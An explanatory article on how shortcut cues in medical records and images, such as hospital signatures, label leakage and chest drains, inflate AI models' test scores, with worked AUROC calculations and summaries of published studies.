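# Shortcut cues in medical, legal and other real-world records that inflate AI performance

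## What a shortcut cue is and how it raises a score

A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in a particular dataset but is not the evidence developers want the model to use. A model that relies on one can do well on a test and badly in practice. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that labelled cows correctly on pasture but failed when they were on a beach, because it relied on grass to identify them.

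Records from hospitals, courts and other institutions contain many such cues because people write them to get a job done rather than for research. A doctor orders a scan because something already looks wrong, and a judge may set out the facts of a case after deciding it. Most of the evidence on the problem comes from medicine. But after reviewing 173 papers for *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (2024), Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues concluded that most machine-learning studies of medical images neither report shortcut learning nor test for it.

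"Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle cues from its owner, according to BIFOLD, a machine-learning institute in Berlin. Psychologists use the horse's name for this kind of false success, and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied it to AI models in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small tag naming the photo's source. The classifier's accuracy on test pictures was excellent, but a map of the pixels that contributed most to its answers centred on the corner with the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's "horse" response weakened sharply, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural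 network trained on the same photographs also scored very well, but its answers rested on the horse and rider, a difference that the test scores did not show. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues gathered this and many similar failures under the name "shortcut learning".

### From a record to a dataset

To train a model, researchers need inputs, such as X-rays or patient files, and a label for each one, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". They usually take both from existing records, which describe what happened only indirectly. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) gives the example of a heart attack, the sudden death of heart muscle. Nobody observes this directly under ordinary clinical conditions, so the record holds laboratory results, images, drug orders, billing codes and notes instead. What goes into it depends on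 the hospital's mix of patients, habits of practice, instruments, staff and financial incentives.

Staff also decide which measurements to take and when, often because they suspect an abnormal result. The mere existence of a test result therefore carries information, whatever the result was. Diagnostic codes have a history of their own. Hospitals finalise them after discharge and use them for billing, and according to Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, they represent clinical thinking as opposed to the state of the patient. (Some of them all but announce that the patient died.)

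Researchers can also introduce cues when they assemble the data. Lasko and colleagues describe a common mistake in work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers use records from admission to the onset of sepsis for patients who developed it, but records from the whole stay for everyone else. Events that typically happen shortly before discharge, such as weaning a patient off a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records without sepsis. A model can use these events to identify patients without sepsis, without using any information about infection.

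### Why a held-out test can miss the cue

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. A sufficiently flexible model can match them by relying on patterns that occur in those examples only by chance, which is called overfitting. To guard against this, researchers split their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, called the held-out part. An overfitted model does badly on the held-out cases because the chance patterns are different there.

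If a shortcut cue runs through the whole source, a random split puts it into the training and test sets in the same proportion. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would solve the task: go by shape, go by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three give correct answers on held-out pictures from the same source, so a high score there cannot show which rule the network has learned. It had learned position. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, its performance dropped to random guessing.

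More pictures of the same sort would not have helped, since they would all have followed the same pattern. More generally, Geirhos and colleagues point out that shortcuts persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

A shortcut cue is easy to confuse with a badly made split. The developers of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, at first divided their data by image rather than by patient, so images of one person could fall on both sides of the split. They could fix that by splitting again, but Lasko and colleagues point out that the corrected model still failed to generalize to other hospitals. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) use "leakage" for both faults and report that it affected 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility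 Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals show that inflated scores are common, but not how many of them come from shortcut cues.

### Two common scores

Most medical models give each case a number, with higher numbers meaning "more likely to be ill". The usual measure of such a model is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

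Studies that sort cases into classes often report macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that really belong to the class) with recall (the share of cases in the class that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick and a model labels everyone healthy. It is right 90% of the time, but its F1 for the sick class is zero and its macro-F1 is 0.47.

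### How much one cue is worth

Suppose a model uses only one cue, which is either present or absent in each case. The cue appears in a share *a* of positive cases and a share *b* of negative cases. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half by convention. The last column of the table shows the calculation for an invented example in which 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people carry the cue.

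| Positive case | Negative case | How often | Points | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the cue | Lacks it | a(1 − b) | 1 | 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 |
| Has the cue | Has it | ab | ½ | 0.08 × ½ = 0.04 |
| Lacks the cue | Lacks it | (1 − a)(1 − b) | ½ | 0.18 × ½ = 0.09 |
| Lacks the cue | Has it | (1 − a)b | 0 | 0.02 × 0 = 0 |

Adding up the points gives

AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + a − b)

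In the invented case that is ½(1 + 0.8 − 0.1) = 0.85, which would be a good score for many published medical models, and reaching it takes no medical knowledge. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same result in the form ½(sensitivity + specificity), where sensitivity is *a* and specificity is 1 − *b*. He also warns that the half point for ties matters a great deal here. If only outright wins counted, the same cue would score 0.72. Most statistical software gives the half point, so a paper would normally report 0.85.

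The AUROC depends only on the gap between *a* and *b*, not on the proportion of sick people in the data. Macro-F1 does change with that proportion. If the model flags everyone who carries the cue, its macro-F1 is 0.85 when half the patients are sick and 0.76 when a tenth are.

Real models seldom rely on one cue alone, and a mixture of cue and medical evidence is harder to spot. Suppose the model ranks patients by the cue first and uses genuine medical evidence only to break ties, and that this evidence puts 70% of the tied pairs in the right order. The AUROC becomes 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.70, or about 0.90. At a second hospital, half of the sick and half of the healthy carry the cue. There, the cue puts a quarter of the pairs in the right order and a quarter in the wrong order by chance, and the medical evidence decides the remaining half, so the AUROC is 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.60. The medical evidence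 alone would have scored 0.70, so the cue inflates the first score and also makes the model rank patients at the second hospital worse than it would have without the cue.

### Three kinds of cue

The first kind of shortcut cue is the outcome itself, written into the input. This is the simplest form of label leakage, which *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2024) defines as contamination of a model's inputs with information about the outcome. *Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit of models that screen for autism, describes two public datasets in which a rule turns questionnaire answers into the label. Developers had given their models those same answers as inputs, so the models reconstructed the scoring rule and learned nothing about autism.

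Other cues reflect what a professional did or thought. An order for antibiotics suggests that a doctor suspected an infection. Lasko and colleagues note that a powerful model can also learn what it means when a particular physician orders a test or when the laboratory runs it at a weekend. The model's score then partly reflects the clinician's judgement, and the developers may take credit for it.

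The third kind is the signature of an institution. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, list scanner artefacts, imaging protocols and hospital workflows among the sources. A signature can raise a model's score whenever hospitals differ in the share of their patients who are ill, as they did in a study of pneumonia models across three hospital systems. If two hospitals supply 100 X-rays each, with 40 sick patients at the first and 10 at the second, the first hospital's signature is on the X-rays of 40 of the 50 sick patients and 60 of the 150 healthy ones. Then *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.4, and the formula gives an AUROC of 0.70 for recognising the hospital alone.

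In this last case the hospital is a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the label, which makes the two correlate even though neither is evidence of the other. Müller and Berens observe that the literature uses "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans" and "confounder" for much the same phenomenon. The kinds of cue also overlap. A prescription is a doctor's action, but if the doctor wrote it because of the diagnosis the model is meant to predict, it also reveals the outcome.

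### Three questions to put to any cue

Whether a cue is a fault depends on what the model is for. Lasko and colleagues argue against calling shortcuts cheating, because an algorithm cannot distinguish the patterns its developers intended it to use from any others. They add that human experts use the same kind of information. For example, a radiologist wants to know who ordered an image and why. Three questions help separate harmless cues from damaging ones.

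A cue can help with a prediction only if it is available when the prediction is needed. A code that the hospital assigns after discharge cannot help a doctor on the day of admission. Dates in the record do not always show whether a cue was available in time, because documentation lags behind events. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders add even the "present on admission" flag after they have assigned the diagnostic codes.

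A model can score well without telling its user anything new. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The model would not have that information for a new patient, and if the doctor already knows that the patient takes the drugs, the prediction is trivial. The problem is subtler with sepsis. Fever and a racing heart come before the formal diagnosis, so a model can use them in time, but by then the condition may be obvious to anyone at the bedside.

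A shortcut cue may not hold in other places or at other times. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that developers should expect performance to vary, since patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over the years. Lasko and colleagues trace the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere.

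A cue can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) reports that the blood-pressure model had a very high AUROC when its developers tested it on unseen data from the following year. This is to be expected, because doctors keep prescribing the same drugs for the same condition from one year to the next. By contrast, a scanner's identity is available at once and may add something to the prediction, but its link to disease can disappear at the next hospital.

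Removing every cue that does not hold at other sites can also lower a model's performance. Lasko and colleagues expect this whenever the rest of the data does not duplicate the removed information, and they think removing all unstable patterns could be disastrous if such patterns are as common in clinical data as they suspect. A hospital that trains a model on its own records, for its own use, might reasonably keep some of these cues. It would still have to keep checking them, because a new scanner or a change in ordering habits can break the link between a cue and the outcome even at the same hospital.

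## Signatures of hospitals, scanners and datasets in medical images

A hospital's signature in its images can greatly increase a model's score. The best-known measurement of this effect is in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana.

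### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

According to labels taken from radiologists' written reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so part of the gap may come from labelling rather than disease.

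Zech and colleagues trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each model's AUROC on images that were not used to train it.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

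The model trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images and 0.815 in Indiana. At each of the two hospitals separately, it did about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone, and it scored far lower than on the pooled images. The pooled score can be higher because AUROC compares pairs of patients, and most pairs in the pooled data consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH.

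The formula for a yes/no cue shows how much the hospital is worth by itself. Let the cue be "this image comes from Mount Sinai". Across the whole dataset, 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images carry it, so *a* is 0.915, and so do 27,881 of the 138,648 negative ones, so *b* is 0.201:

AUROC = ½(1 + 0.915 − 0.201) = 0.857

Zech and colleagues ran the same check on their test images. A model that ranked patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, without using the images, scored 0.861.

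The same counts can account for nearly all of the 0.931. In about 73% of the pairs, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH. In another 18% both are from Mount Sinai, and in 7% both are from NIH. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and uses medical evidence only within each hospital, where it scores 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Its pooled AUROC would be 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or about 0.93. This does not prove that the model worked that way, since Mount Sinai's patients may really have looked sicker. But the model could have reached its pooled score without reading lungs any better than it did at each hospital separately.

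The difference matters for screening. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the model correctly cleared 71% of the negative images in the pooled test. With the threshold reset separately for each site to catch 95% of cases there, it cleared 45% at Mount Sinai, 23% at NIH and 23% at Indiana.

Pooling the data may still have been worthwhile. In Indiana, the pooled model scored higher than either single-hospital model, although Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for its score ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

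### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system from the image alone. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because many other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the cause is small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

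Departments within a single hospital can also leave signatures in their images. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

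A model can recognize a cue perfectly and still add little to its score by using it. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, and the wards supplied more than nine in ten of the images. With these figures, the formula gives an AUROC of only 0.51 for predicting pneumonia from the department alone. The hospital was so informative because pneumonia rates differed widely between Mount Sinai and NIH.

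### Varying only the gap between hospitals

To test this directly, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. They trained a model on each set and tested it on new images from the same hospitals and on the images from Indiana. The third column of the table shows the result of applying the yes/no formula to each pair of rates.

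| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the gap between the rates widened in either direction, the internal score rose but the score in Indiana did not. The Indiana score appears to have fallen, but there were so few pneumonia cases there that the confidence intervals overlap. The rise in the internal score is better established. The number of patients and the overall rate of disease cannot explain it, because neither changed.

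### COVID-19 datasets built from separate sources

In the pneumonia data, the hospital only partly predicted the diagnosis. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers assembled datasets in which the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly, because they took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. This makes *a* equal 1 and *b* equal 0 in the formula, so a model that only recognises the source scores a perfect 1.0.

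In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a COVID-19 dataset whose positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. Other researchers had gathered the 408 positives from journal figures and websites, and the negatives came from the NIH collection. Models trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

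In the Spanish images, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. The researchers had expected a cleaner dataset because a single research team had published both collections. Models trained on these images also scored well on internal tests but poorly on the other dataset.

Performance can drop between datasets for reasons other than shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found the same gap when they tried simpler models, which might have generalized better. Journal figures may also show unusually clear cases, whereas the Spanish positive cases were identified by laboratory tests and included people whose lungs looked normal. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

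They then edited the images, in one pair swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This pair shows that a marker could dominate the model's answer, but not how much of the overall score came from markers.

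### Why an external test can share the cue

An external test exposes a cue only if the cue stops predicting the label at the new hospital. If 60% of sick patients and 30% of healthy patients carry the cue at both hospitals, the cue alone gives an AUROC of 0.65 at both, and comparing the two scores does not reveal it.

DeGrave and colleagues found possible cues of this kind. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray's projection at new hospitals. The projection is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body, either front to back or back to front. Staff often choose the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill for the standard one, so projection could be linked to disease in many hospitals. The position of the patient's shoulders in the frame also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained in the external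 test may therefore also depend on cues, and the researchers conclude that only a minority of the total came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Treatment also leaves cues of this kind, such as the chest drains doctors insert for a collapsed lung.

### Contrast and sharpness

An X-ray image's contrast and sharpness vary with the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. These differences remain after developers crop out markers and arrows. Disease also changes the contrast of an X-ray, so correcting these differences risks removing medical evidence.

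Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, measured sharpness and contrast cues separately. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, split them at random and altered the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only about sharpness, since none of the images showed disease. They trained a second network on contrast in the same way. They then checked both networks on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals in the same months. Each network scored close to 0.5, as expected, and 1.00 after the researchers artificially added the cue it was trained to detect.

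On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness network separated positive from negative images with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast network did so with an AUROC of 0.81. Neither network's training images included any COVID-19 cases. On three other collections, from the University of Wisconsin, Valencia and MIDRC, a large American archive, both networks had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

The researchers then trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford images:

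| Trained on | Internal AUROC | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing by internal score would have picked the worse model. The experiment does not show how much of the 1.00 came from contrast and sharpness, because the sources of COVIDx may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that how researchers collect negative cases matters a great deal. DeGrave and colleagues also used the Valencian project in this table, taking the positives for their second dataset from it and the negatives from a separate, older collection. Zhang and colleagues took both from the Valencian project.

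Synthetic images can also introduce a shortcut cue if a developer adds them to only one class. When Zhang and colleagues compared real chest X-rays with convincing synthetic ones, the contrast network separated them almost perfectly.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

COVID-19 affects the lungs, so a COVID-19 model might always be using some real evidence. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, chose labels for which X-rays could hardly contain any. They trained models on knee X-rays to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans, as Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease, and numbered more than 25,000, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

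The models reached an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The researchers attribute this to confounders such as X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted the clinical centre from knee X-rays with more than 95% accuracy. The centres also had different patients. If people near one centre drink less beer than people near another, recognising the centre helps to predict who avoids beer.

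The centre alone is unlikely to explain the result. By the formula, a single yes/no cue gives 0.73 only if it is 46 percentage points more common among abstainers than among drinkers, a very large difference between sites. The models probably combined several weaker cues, which would fit the researchers' difficulty in removing them. Dartmouth Health reports that when they blocked one cue, the model learned another it had not used before, and that these attempts were only marginally successful. The models could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

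This matters most for claims that AI has found a new sign of disease in an image. These models reached an AUROC of 0.73 when predicting beer drinking, a score that might look like a discovery if the label were a disease.

### Foundation models for tissue slides

In the examples so far, the cue raised a score because it was linked to a label in the training data. Foundation models can pick up site signatures before anyone has chosen a label. Developers train these large networks once on broad data, and others then adapt them to many tasks. In pathology, they turn a small patch of a microscope slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar patches should get similar embeddings. A hospital can then train a small classifier on the embeddings, for example to find tumours.

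Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and some of the differences are easy to see. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows patches of the same kind of tissue from two Dutch hospitals, with those from Utrecht markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen. Developers usually train foundation models without labels, using methods meant to capture any difference between images. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that this includes technical differences.

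de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, meaning the patches with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index adds up two counts over all patches and divides one by the other:

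robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If a typical patch had 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre, the index would be 0.75. A value above 1 means that cancer type shapes the embeddings more than the centre does. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon scored 0.84, and its successor, Phikon-v2, scored lower, at 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings correctly identified the cancer type of 83% of patches and the medical centre of 99.3%.

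The researchers also looked at which neighbours caused the wrong answers of a classifier that copies the labels of a patch's nearest neighbours. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

Kömen and colleagues extended this work into PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index still measures whether biology or medical centre dominates among a patch's neighbours, but it uses a different scale, so its values can't be compared with the earlier ones. The benchmark also measures how far performance drops in downstream tasks and whether the embeddings cluster overall by biology or by centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 models and that no model was fully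 robust. Models trained on more data tended to do better.

BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the source hospital could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. It also describes a classifier that labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue for the training data. The Berlin company Aignostics helped develop the PathoROB benchmark and uses it to promote its own foundation model, but the benchmark and its data are open.

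A classifier built on a model with a low index will not necessarily fail. The signature becomes a shortcut when hospital and diagnosis are linked in the classifier's training data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, tested seven models under controlled changes of stain and scanner. It found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. This test is narrower than PathoROB, since hospitals also differ in how they take and prepare tissue. Further training can raise the index, to about 0.9 in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

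Developers who adapt foundation models often do not check for such failures at other hospitals. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted these models to medical images and could confirm an independent external test in only 173 (24.5%).

### Machines of the same model

Using the same equipment at every hospital may not be enough to remove these signatures, as Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) show in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light, which can reveal blood oxygen levels. The researchers examined four machines of the same commercial model and found differences in background noise, laser energy and the membrane covering the probe. Some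 machines also had faulty sensors that left streaks in the image.

Two of the machines supplied images of 295 people, about half of them with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The researchers corrected the images for known faults, which removed most of the visible differences. A network still identified which machine had taken an image with an AUROC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 from a patch of tissue only 3 millimetres square when it had images at several wavelengths of light, and 0.74 with a single wavelength.

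Next, the researchers trained models to detect the disease while varying how strongly the machine correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. They measured this with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. A model trained at 0 performed about equally well on every test set. A model trained at −0.5 did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one in the same direction, but its AUROC fell steadily as the correlation weakened or reversed. Bias was already evident at a strength of 0.25, and at full strength the models' answers depended entirely on the machine.

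These values convert to AUROC. If half the people are ill and each machine supplies half the images, the gap between *a* and *b* equals the magnitude of the phi coefficient. When that is 0.5, knowing the machine alone gives an AUROC of ½(1 + 0.5) = 0.75. Detecting the disease from the tissue gave about 0.77. The two were therefore about equally useful, but the machine was much easier to recognise. Bender and colleagues expect less harm where the medical task is easier or the machines are harder to tell apart.

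The two machines were different versions of the same model, so some of the effect may come from the version rather than the individual machine. A study that uses a single machine can still have this problem, because sensors wear out and manufacturers update software. If the study scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, the condition of the machine can predict the diagnosis.

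## Treatment devices and clinicians' marks in medical images

Hospitals unintentionally leave identifying traces in their images. Images can also show things that staff added deliberately because they already knew or suspected what was wrong, such as a tube that treats a disease or ink around a suspicious mole. Because these cues follow from the diagnosis, they can predict it very well.

### Chest drains

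Chest drains are the best-studied example. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors usually diagnose it from an X-ray and often insert a drain to let the air out. Staff then take another X-ray to see whether the lung has re-expanded. If some air remains, the radiologist's report still mentions a pneumothorax, and software that extracts labels from reports labels the new image positive too. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) notes that popular chest X-ray datasets often contain such post-treatment images. It also mentions a similar link between ECG cables and atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung's tissue.

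In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and scored the two groups separately. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, against 0.87 overall. The share of the model's alarms that were correct was 90% with drains and 60% without.

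By their count, 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. A pneumothorax can kill if left untreated but is usually harmless after treatment.

A tool's overall detection rate can hide poor performance on untreated patients. Suppose a test contains 100 patients with a pneumothorax, 80 treated and 20 untreated, and a tool detects 95% of the treated cases (76) and 60% of the untreated ones (12). Its overall detection rate is 88%, so a hospital that sees only this figure would expect it to miss about one case in eight. However, it misses two in five of the untreated patients, who are the ones the tool is for. Adding another 100 treated patients to the test would raise the overall rate to 91.5% without any improvement in the tool.

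### The same gap in other datasets and models

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with new models and a second dataset. They trained the models only on CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH images. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and none of the images without a pneumothorax showed a drain. Within each dataset, the test sets differed only in the share of pneumothorax images that showed a drain. The table gives the average AUROC of the models trained on 24,000 images.

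| Positive images in the test | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The bottom row shows how well the models performed when no image contained a drain. A developer who looked only at the middle row would have overestimated that performance by 0.04 on CheXpert and 0.09 on the NIH images. The gap between the top and bottom rows also appeared with training sets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 images. It was wider on the NIH images, so this is another cue that can still affect results in an external test.

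Vision-language models, trained on images and text together, have the same weakness. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them without further training. For each X-ray, they checked whether the model placed it closer to the phrase "Chest Pneumothorax" or to "Chest No Findings". They scored the answers with an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, is little evidence of robustness, because it did no better than guessing on pneumothorax in another of the study's tests.

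Larger pneumothoraces are easier to see, but they did not seem more likely to have a drain in data from a university hospital in Munich. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) used 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, labelled by hand for tubes and the width of the air gap. About 72% of the smallest pneumothoraces had a tube, 76% of the medium ones and 72% of the largest.

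### Why the size of the gap varies

The gap depends heavily on which healthy patients the test uses for comparison. Rudolph and colleagues ran a public version of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, on the Munich images. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the size of the pneumothorax, when it had to tell treated patients from healthy ones without a tube. The AUROC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.59 when the model had to tell untreated patients from healthy ones who had a tube for some other reason, which is close to chance even for the largest pneumothoraces.

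In the whole Munich collection, 73.3% of patients with a pneumothorax and 13.1% of the others had a tube. By the formula for a yes/no cue, looking only for the tube would give

AUROC = ½(1 + 0.733 − 0.131) = 0.80

CheXNet scored between 0.72 and 0.82 on the same patients. A person who judged the images only by whether they showed a tube would have done as well or better for much of that range.

This helps to explain a much smaller gap in a recent study. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on the image features of MedCLIP, one of the five models that had shown a gap in the earlier comparison. They also looked for traces of the drain in each layer of the network. On the NIH images, the classifier's AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a difference of only 0.028. But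 their counts split both the sick and the healthy images by drain, so the 0.840 appears to compare sick and healthy patients who all have a drain, and the drain cannot help tell them apart. A small gap in such a test does not show that the model ignores drains, because reliance on them would only show up when the test mixes patients with and without them.

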